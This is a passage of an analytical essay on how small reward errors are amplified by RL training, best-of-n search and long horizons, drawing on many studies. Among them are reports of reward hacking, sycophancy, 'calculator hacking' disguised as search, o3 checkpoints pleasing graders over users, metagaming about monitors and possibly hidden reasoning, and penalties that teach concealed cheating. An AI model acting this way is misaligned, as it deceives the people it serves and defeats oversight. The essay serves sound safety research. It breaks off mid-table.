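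| KL penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Needless checks after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | over 99% |

Only the ratio of the bonus ε to β matters, so a bonus of 0.01 at β = 0.001 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.1 at β = 0.01. The habit becomes rarer if it lowers total reward. For example, if the check earns a bonus of 0.01 but lowers the rest of the reward by 0.02, the net effect is −0.01, and training at β = 0.01 cuts the habit from 1% to about 0.4%. Training harder, with a lower β, would cut it further.

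Even when the model makes the needless check 99% of the time, the bonus for it is still only 0.1. If the developers deducted 0.12 for each needless check and trained the original model again at β = 0.01, it would make the check only about 0.1% of the time.

A deployed model may be harder to deter from checking. If the downside of a check was always the same in training, a model that always checks and a model that checks only when the benefit outweighs the downside would have earned identical rewards. The formula can't predict which model training will produce. The first would keep checking even when a user increased the downside, so it would count as compulsive on one of the tests, although the behaviour came from an ordinary scoring mistake.

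The penalty also protects less if developers use each trained model as the starting point for the next. With the same faulty bonus and β = 0.05, the habit's frequency rises from 1% to 7%, then 36%, 80% and 97% over four rounds.

### How a slight majority becomes near uniformity

The same arithmetic applies when raters disagree but none of them has made a mistake. Reward models often learn from pairs of answers, and the usual method sets the difference between the two scores to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

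Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the starting model gives each equally often. When β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. At β = 0.01, even a 51% majority is enough to make the model give A 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse", because minority preferences almost disappear. The paper proposes replacing the KL penalty with a term that favours varied output, so that the model's answers would split in the same proportions as the raters' preferences.

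Collapse does more damage when the majority preference is a bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia analyse the case where raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user. Training increases agreement if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than its other answers. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correction, and the starting model flatters 10% of the time. At β = 0.05, the trained model flatters 86% of the time. Shapira and colleagues propose deducting just enough reward from agreeing answers to prevent this increase, which in this example is 0.2.

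### How the goblins multiplied

ChatGPT's creature metaphors are an example of a small scoring error growing in a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming.

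Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could select this personality, which came with instructions to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

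The instructions accounted for only part of this. OpenAI compared answers to the same task and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour those that mentioned creatures. Answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This figure measures how consistent the bias was, not how large. A small bias would be enough to make these words frequent if the KL penalty was weak, by the formula above.

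The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. We would expect this if training shifted a tendency that both conditions shared. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises a 1% rate to about 7%, and a 0.01% rate to about 0.07%.

Some of the model's outputs then became examples for later training, which gave the habit a second way to spread. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

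OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them.

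Some commentators have compared the goblins to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can into them. They argue that runaway optimization doesn't require a cunning agent, because training on a narrow reward spread the habit far beyond its original setting without any planning by the model. They also suspect that similar habits go unnoticed, because a shift in how a model frames ambiguous questions is much harder to search for than the word "goblin".

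The comparison with Bostrom's story holds for amplification and spread, but not for the frightening part, in which the machine resists anyone who tries to stop it. OpenAI reports no sign that a model sacrificed anything to mention a goblin or tried to get around the instruction in Codex. The habit did outlast the reward, but any habit persists once a model's weights are fixed.

### Habits that spread without a bonus

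Correcting the reward doesn't always prevent this kind of growth. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that a habit can spread because it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons. They compare this to a Soviet experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and curled tails within a few generations.

Their analysis recovers the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a habit that is visible in the model's answers, it is:

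change in frequency = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if the step favours answers with the habit, whatever the reason. Suppose a step raises the probability of these answers by 10% relative to the others. A habit that appears in 1% of answers then gains about 0.1 percentage points, while one that appears in 50% gains about 2.5. A habit that never appears can't grow, and one that does appear grows slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

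To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then measured how much wrong hints swayed the model on 512 test questions.

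Hints that had been right 10% or 25% of the time had almost no effect by the end of training. When the hints had been right at least half the time, five of the nine runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong hint. The other four runs used the same reward but did not produce such a model, so chance differences during training matter a lot.

The models that followed hints had learned a worse policy than solving the arithmetic. Runs without hints reached 99% accuracy, so the models could learn to solve it, and following a hint that is right half the time earns only about half as much reward. More optimization could in principle have removed the habit, but a model that nearly always follows the hint rarely uses any other method, and training can't reinforce a better method that the model doesn't use.

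Hitchhiking can also stop early. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model as it learned to solve word problems. Features that were initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, but they levelled off after three to five training steps while accuracy kept improving. The Price equation closely matched the measured changes, with a correlation of 0.98, but it accounts for each step after the fact and can't be used to forecast where training will end.

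The training method can also amplify a tiny bonus. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. In the version that Soubki and colleagues set out, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers to a coding task are all correct, and one gets an extra 0.01 for a needless check. The standard deviation is only 0.0033, so dividing by it puts that answer 3 points ahead of the rest. A bonus of 0.1 would give the same result. If half the answers had been wrong, the standard deviation would have been about 0.5, and the 0.01 bonus would have put that answer only 0.02 points ahead of the other correct ones.

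A scoring error could therefore have little influence while a model is still learning a task and much more once it almost always succeeds. Training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid this magnification. Even with it, a rare habit would take time to become common. If a model makes a needless check in 1% of its attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no such check, so the program can't compare attempts with and without one.

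### Higher scores and worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the wider effects of a flawed score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized language models against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score followed this curve:

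score = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score peaks at d = 4.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 12. Larger reward models did better. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model.

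These models were tiny by current standards, and the curves show overall quality but not which habits caused the decline. Developers now publish rates for particular habits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. It was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In GPT-5.1, it was the most frequent of the misaligned behaviours OpenAI tracked across the GPT-5 series.

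The habit was still present in GPT-5.4. Before release, OpenAI tried to predict how often it would occur by replaying old conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, while the actual rate was 35.2, or about one in 2,800 turns. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A developer could easily miss such a quirk before release if it depends on how real tools behave.

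Such rates don't consistently rise or fall as models improve. For many categories of misbehaviour, GPT-5.4 had about the same rate as GPT-5.2. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of extra training, because successive models differ in many other ways.

### Does more training teach models to please the grader?

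Checkpoints from a single training run allow a cleaner comparison. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) examined several from a run used in building OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They tested whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward, even when others wanted something else.

Researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using comprehensions minus the second's, so rates of 80% and 30% give a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership's preference instead of the graders' would have a negative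 gap. In other versions of the test, the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or with a fictional EU law.

The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In one test, it had to promise not to use a restricted tool it needed for the task, and whether it kept the promise varied with that belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) limits the finding to "some coding and alignment tasks".

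A model like this could act on a scoring error without thousands of small updates. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Unlike a rigid habit, this behaviour should change as soon as the model's belief about the grader changes. It would therefore probably pass a devaluation test, even though it could do more harm than a habit that fails one.

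The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The effect didn't appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

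One possible explanation is the variety of the training tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

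Suppose a model has a trick that works on only one type of task and a general tendency to work out what the grader wants, and it starts out 100 times more likely to use the trick. Each training step multiplies the odds of every strategy that works on that task by 1.02. After 400 steps on the type of task where the trick works, both have grown equally, so the trick is still ahead. If the 400 steps are instead split evenly across ten types of task, the trick is rewarded in only 40 of them and its odds slightly more than double. The general tendency is rewarded in all 400, so its odds grow about 2,750-fold and it ends up about 12 times as likely as the trick.

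The same reasoning would apply to a harmless quirk. A bonus for re-checking work could affect almost every coding task, so varied training would keep reinforcing the habit. Training would reinforce a liking for one library function only on the few tasks where that function was useful.

### Does task completion crowd out other motives?

A broader claim, popular in online discussions of AI safety, is that heavy reinforcement learning makes models obsessed with completing their tasks. Developers often choose training tasks that a model can barely complete. Proponents argue that attention to anything else makes success on these tasks less likely, so training gradually removes that attention.

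The KL penalty formula shows how a small reward error could produce a frequent behaviour. Suppose an assistant asks for permission before 90% of risky steps. In the training environment nobody replies, so asking lowers its average score by 0.05. At a penalty weight of β = 0.01, the trained assistant asks before only 6% of risky steps. It asks less because the scorer gave it no credit for caution, not because it has a new desire to take risks. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes environments of this kind, where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task and so rewards completion in every situation.

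Some recent incidents fit the claim, such as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable. But this doesn't show that the motive to finish has grown, because a more capable model with the same motive would also find cleverer hacks.

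Other results from the o3 run are hard to reconcile with a steadily growing obsession. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. But in one test where the model could lie to a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant net change. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare in the training environments.

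Between the end of this run and the released model, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test that pressured o3 to falsify records. They rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in another test, where o3 was told that a high score would block its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large fall happened because the model's motives improved or because it learned not to write down its reasoning about the grader.

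Reinforcement learning can also strengthen other motives if developers reward them. If the assistant above received a reward of 0.06 for asking permission, asking would slightly increase its net reward, and at β = 0.01 it would ask 96% of the time. OpenAI tried something similar by training a model mostly on standard tasks and adding a small share of data that rewarded beneficial traits. The model's alignment improved on tests that went beyond that data. On OpenAI's measures of such traits, its models' scores also rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

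These findings are evidence against the claim that heavy training inevitably removes every motive except task completion. They are compatible with the weaker claim that training gradually removes unrewarded motives that lower the score.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

Deducting points for a bad habit works only on the cases the scorer can detect. Suppose a model has two ways to cheat, each with a bonus of 0.1. Before training, it uses the obvious one 1% of the time and the subtle one 0.01% of the time. If a monitor catches the obvious one and the developers deduct enough points to suppress it, training at β = 0.01 still multiplies the odds of the subtle one by about 22,000, and the model ends up using it 69% of the time.

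Hu and colleagues therefore tried to contain cheating instead of penalizing it. When their monitor detects a hack, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. This prevented reward hacks, including some the monitor missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

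## How search before answering magnifies errors in the score

Searching through many candidate answers can make a quirk more common in the answers users receive, even though search, unlike training, doesn't change the quirk's bonus, ε. The score can also overstate how good those answers are.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose 100 answers are equally good, but the scorer makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will score about 2.5 points above average, entirely because of error. The highest estimate tends to be a large overestimate, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

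Search can still be useful, because answers usually differ in quality too. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 100 answers scores about 3.5 on average, half from quality and half from error. The winner among 1,000 answers scores about 4.6. The error in the winning score rises from about 1.8 points to 2.3, but the quality of the winning answer rises by the same amount.

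The simplest method of this kind is best-of-n:

1. The model writes n answers to the same question, independently of one another.
2. A reward model scores each answer.
3. The system returns the answer with the highest score.

Only the ranking matters, so doubling every score would not change which answer wins. As n grows, the winner comes from a smaller group at the top of the ranking. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that at n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers. A fault that affects only this 1% would barely change a reward model's average accuracy, but it could spoil about half of the answers users see.

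### How often a quirk wins

Suppose the quality of the checking assistant's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the answers include a needless check. Each answer's score is its true quality, plus a fixed bonus if it includes the check. The table shows how often the highest-scoring answer includes the check.

| Number of candidates, n | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 2 |
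|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 90% |

With the smaller bonus, the quirk stays uncommon even when the search picks the best of 1,000 answers, because an answer without the check can easily win by being slightly better. The winner usually scores a little above 3, and answers with the check are only about 4.5 times as common at that score as they are overall.

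With the larger bonus, the quirk comes to dominate the winning answers, but more search still improves their quality. The winner's average quality is about 2.2 at n = 100, 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 2.7 at n = 10,000. A perfect scorer would pick answers averaging 3.2 at n = 1,000, so the quirk lowers quality by about 0.8 points there. The loss can never exceed 2 points, because an answer can't win if another is more than 2 points better.

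The effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to the differences in quality among the candidates. If the task becomes easier, so that the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.25, a bonus of 0.5 equals two standard deviations. At n = 1,000, an answer with the quirk is then chosen 65% of the time instead of 4.4%. A more capable model could therefore show a quirk more often simply because its answers are all about equally good.

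A quirk can also spread when the scorer gives it no bonus on average. Suppose the scorer is less reliable on answers that contain the needless check, and adds a random error to their scores that has a standard deviation of 1 and is as likely to be negative as positive. Search then picks an answer with the check 12% of the time at n = 1,000 and 30% at n = 10,000, well above the rates for a steady bonus of 0.5. This happens because search keeps answers that the scorer overrated and discards those it underrated.

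### When more search makes answers worse

In these examples, the winner's quality keeps rising with n. It can also fall, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They treat best-of-n as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with right answers scoring higher on average (μ) but wrong answers having a larger standard deviation (σ). A small search then mostly finds right answers, because of their higher average. A large search mostly finds wrong ones, because their scores reach further into the extremes. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly:

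n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.2 about 270,000. The formula gives only rough estimates, and accuracy may peak somewhat before n*, but a small change in the spread of scores can determine whether a developer ever encounters the problem.

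The shape of the error's tail, or how quickly large errors become rare, also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as true quality plus error. Suppose an answer scores 20, and quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the error is also normal with the same spread, the most likely explanation is a quality of 10 and an error of 10, because two values of 10 are more likely than one of 20 and one of 0. A very high score is then good evidence of quality.

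Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x³ of exceeding x. An error above 20 then happens once in 8,000 answers, while a quality of 20 practically never occurs. An answer that scores above 20 is therefore probably ordinary, with a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then as the score threshold rises, the average quality of answers above it approaches that of answers chosen at random. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

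Gui and colleagues extend this to best-of-n when true quality has an upper limit:

- **Normal errors:** the winner's quality keeps rising towards the best possible.
- **Errors whose tail shrinks at a fixed exponential rate:** quality levels off somewhere above the average.
- **Heavier-tailed errors:** quality eventually returns to that of a random answer, even if a moderate amount of search helped.

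All three results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on quality. If the scorer is least reliable on bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make the top-scoring answer worse than a random pick. Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which answers of middling quality have errors with a standard deviation of 2 and all others have none. The errors average zero, but as the score threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers still falls back to zero.

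Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model trained with a KL penalty can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to its starting point. It does this by occasionally producing an enormously overrated answer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because limiting n also limits how far the average score can rise.

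### What real reward models do

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that quality fell as language models were trained harder against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those reward models depended on quality, for instance because the features that inflated the score also made answers worse. If so, light-tailed errors would do little to rule out a fall in quality.

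Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using public sets of 32 answers per question. In six of them, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked when search chose from 2 answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose from 32. With three others, search reduced accuracy from the first extra answer onward, by 8 to 17 points.

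This kind of failure was therefore uncommon in these data, but serious where it occurred. Ordinary tests could also detect it. A measure of how well a reward model ranked answers overall was almost as good at predicting where a limit on n would help as a measure based only on the top scores.

However, testing a small search can't rule out trouble in a larger one. Suppose the top 0.1% of the scorer's ranking consists of wrong answers that it badly overrates. The search picks one of these answers 1% of the time at n = 10, but 63% of the time at n = 1,000. A developer who tested only up to n = 10 would rarely see the problem.

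### Is rising and then falling quality inevitable?

Khalaf and colleagues argue that this rise and fall is inevitable in a broad class of methods, including best-of-n. Their theorem covers methods with a single setting, such as n, that steadily shifts selection towards higher scores. Under the theorem, true quality then either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The last pattern occurs when true quality increases with the score at the bottom of the scale but decreases with it at the very top.

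So even by their own theorem, the decline is inevitable only if the highest-scoring answers get worse as their scores rise. The theorem also needs another condition. Suppose the only right answers are those in the top 0.01% of the ranking and those between the top 1% and the median. Best-of-n is then right 49% of the time at n = 1, 90% at n = 10, 10% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000, so its accuracy rises, falls and rises again. Gui and colleagues supply the missing condition. They prove that, as n grows, the winner's quality can't switch between rising and falling more often than quality does along the ranking, so it has at most one peak if quality along the ranking has at most one peak.

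Khalaf and colleagues propose a remedy called HedgeTune. The program takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a better but more expensive judge, and finds the value of n beyond which a larger search would stop helping. If quality can change direction more than once as n grows, the program might pick the wrong value.

HedgeTune can also adjust a gentler method called soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has an equal chance, and at very large λ the method always picks the one with the highest score. Suppose there are two candidates, a quirky answer that scores 3.5 and an ordinary one that scores 3.3. The method picks the quirky answer 55% of the time at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 10. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and quality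 for the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more candidates, the best value of λ gave around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it chooses an answer for each prompt. It is more cautious when many answers score near the maximum. The paper calls this a heavy tail, although Kwa and colleagues use the term for rare, extreme errors. The method outperformed fixed rules in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

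### Scoring cautiously

A scorer can also reduce the scores that are less reliable. In the earlier example, the scores of answers with a needless check contained as much random error as quality. Halving those scores would correct for this, since on average only half of each score reflects quality. An answer with a needless check would then be chosen less than 0.1% of the time at n = 1,000, instead of 12%. The scorer has to identify which scores are unreliable, because halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

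In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate this unreliability with a second network. They train it on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so they deduct points. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to an arithmetic question first out of 1,000, and the deduction moved it down to 996th.

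They tested the method with a small language model and searches of up to n = 512 answers. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| Other difficult reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

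In Yu and colleagues' figures, accuracy on the first test declines slightly after its peak, although they describe it as improving steadily with n. The deduction reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, which suggests that the reward model did more harm than good there.

This kind of caution may not help with a common quirk. If the checking assistant often makes needless checks, the second network will be trained on many examples of them and may rate them as normal. The method is better suited to catching bizarre answers that exploit the scorer.

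*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) examines how accurate a score must be to guide a search through a long chain of steps. The search method is sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps several partial solutions and repeatedly drops the less promising ones and copies the rest. The paper proves that if the scores of partial solutions are consistent from one step to the next to within an error of about 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the computation needed grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially.

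The error per step has to shrink as the chain gets longer because errors compound. Over 100 steps, an error of 1% per step compounds to a factor of at most about 2.7, while 10% could compound to nearly 14,000. But Zhu and Lu measure success by the final score, whatever it favours. If that score includes a bonus for needless checks, accurate guidance just helps the system find those checks sooner.

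### Choosing from the best tenth

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits the search itself. It starts with ordinary actions, such as those a person might take or a model would normally produce. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

However the scorer goes wrong, choosing from the top tenth makes any given action at most ten times as likely as before. So if ordinary actions cause an average harm of H, the quantilizer causes an average harm of at most H/q. For example, if one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a disastrous one at most once in 1,000 times, even if the scorer gives every disaster a perfect score.

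In the earlier example with a bonus of 2, this quantilizer makes a needless check 7.5% of the time and has an average quality of about 1.7. Best-of-1,000 makes the check 65% of the time and has an average quality of 2.4. A small best-of-n search has a similar guarantee, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it would be without the search. Lowering q or raising n produces better answers but weakens the guarantee.

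The guarantee depends on how harmful ordinary actions already are, because it allows up to ten times that harm. It also weakens over a series of decisions. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 separately at each of three steps could make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely. Limiting harm also doesn't ensure any benefit. Kwa and colleagues' result implies that if errors are heavy-tailed, choosing from an ever smaller top fraction eventually gives average quality.

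### Would an agent search for flaws in its own values?

In best-of-n, an outside program picks the highest-scoring answer, regardless of what the model prefers. An agent that makes its own plans might behave differently. In essays from 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent's values guide its search and shouldn't be treated as a grader whose score the agent tries to maximize.

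An agent that wants a high grade has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. An agent that wants working code doesn't, because a plan that only looks as if it will work won't give it working code. An agent's values also affect which plans it thinks of and when it stops looking. Someone who wants to help a friend usually thinks of a few sensible things and does one of them, rather than searching through every possible action for the one that would feel most helpful.

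However, because of the optimizer's curse, even an agent with no wish to be fooled will tend to pick a plan it has overrated when it compares 1,000 of them. Turner's agent has a reason to correct for this, by distrusting plans that seem surprisingly good or by searching less, but an agent that only wants a high grade has no such reason.

Neither correction removes a genuine quirk. If the assistant really values checks, a plan full of easy checks is good by its own standards, though the developers would object. Turner's argument is therefore stronger against mistaken estimates than against values that differ slightly from what the developers intended.

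The value-fragility argument addresses the second problem. It holds that very strong optimization of slightly wrong values leads to outcomes that people would find nearly worthless. Suppose the assistant values a finished task at 1 and each check at 0.01. If it finds a type of check that uses only a thousandth of the resources a task needs, it can trade one task for 1,000 checks, worth 10 in total. The best plan by its own values is then to do nothing but check.

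The example assumes that the value of checks adds up without limit. If all the checks together could never be worth more than 0.05, even an agent that searched perfectly would give up at most 0.05 worth of finished work. So whether a small quirk becomes the whole plan depends on both how hard the agent searches and whether the quirk's value levels off.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes an intermediate position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems will end up with strange drives and that superintelligent ones will optimize for them with disastrous results. Carlsmith accepts that an AI optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers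 should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which depends more on motives about actions, such as refusing to lie, than on goals for the distant future.

Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate more error. An image classifier may recognise cats differently from how humans do, and carefully designed pictures may fool it, yet it can still be reliable enough on the pictures it is given in practice. Similarly, an AI might avoid lying because of a concept that differs slightly from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". This is dangerous only if the AI encounters situations where the two concepts would lead to different behaviour, and the difference causes serious harm.

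The comparison with cat pictures is weakest when the AI also searches hard. Suppose its version of honesty fails to rule out one dishonest plan in 10,000. If it considers ten dishonest plans, the chance that it misses at least one is about 0.1%. If it considers 100,000, the chance is over 99.99%. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, in which an AI blocked from one harmful plan finds a similar one that its rules don't cover. Making the rules absolute could instead lead an AI to become obsessed with minimizing the chance that anything it does counts as a lie. He also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI systems smarter than people.

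Late checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 often did what they believed a grader would reward, even when users or developers wanted something else. Training can therefore produce, at least to some extent, the kind of agent that Turner warns against building. But the grader was outside the model, so this doesn't show that such an agent would search for flaws in its own values.

Researchers could test this more directly by planting a known flaw. They could train a coding agent to value well-tested code but count a certain type of empty test as real. They would then raise the number of plans it considers from 10 to 10,000 and record how often the chosen plan relies on empty tests. In one condition, the agent would generate the plans and choose one itself. In the other, an outside program would pick the plan the agent rated highest.

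If Turner is right, reliance on empty tests should rise much more when the outside program chooses than when the agent does. If the value-fragility argument applies even at this scale, reliance should rise steeply in both conditions. The researchers could also tell the agent that the tests are empty. An agent that had only overrated the tests should then stop using them, while one that valued them for their own sake should keep using them.

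To test Carlsmith's view, the researchers could plant the same flaw in a goal, such as producing as much tested code as possible, and in a rule against submitting untested code. His view predicts that as the search considers more plans, the goal will lead to many more empty tests, while the rule will stay fairly reliable on realistic tasks. If the rule failed just as quickly, that would be evidence against his view. If nothing changed even at 10,000 plans, the question would remain open for much larger searches, because a flaw that affects one plan in a million would rarely have come up.

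## Longer reasoning, longer tasks and longer horizons

A search compares many answers to the same question. Developers can also let a single agent reason longer or take more steps on a task, or they can make distant rewards count for more. The effect of this last change is the easiest to calculate. It can let a tiny bonus dominate an agent's behaviour even though the bonus itself never grows.

### When it pays to put off finishing

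The checking assistant has finished its code and can hand it in for a reward of R = 1, which ends the task. Alternatively, it can make one more useless check first. The check earns the bonus ε, but the reward for finishing then comes a step later and is worth only γR. The check is the better choice if:

ε + γR > R, which is the same as ε > (1 − γ)R

After the check, the assistant faces the same choice again. If one check was worth making, so is the next, so the assistant never hands in the code. The only penalty for a check here is the delay, which comes to 0.02 at γ = 0.98, the same as the penalty for a check in the earlier examples.

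The table shows what happens with ε = 0.01. Endless checking is worth ε/(1 − γ) in total.

| Horizon in steps | Cost of one step's delay | Value of checking forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
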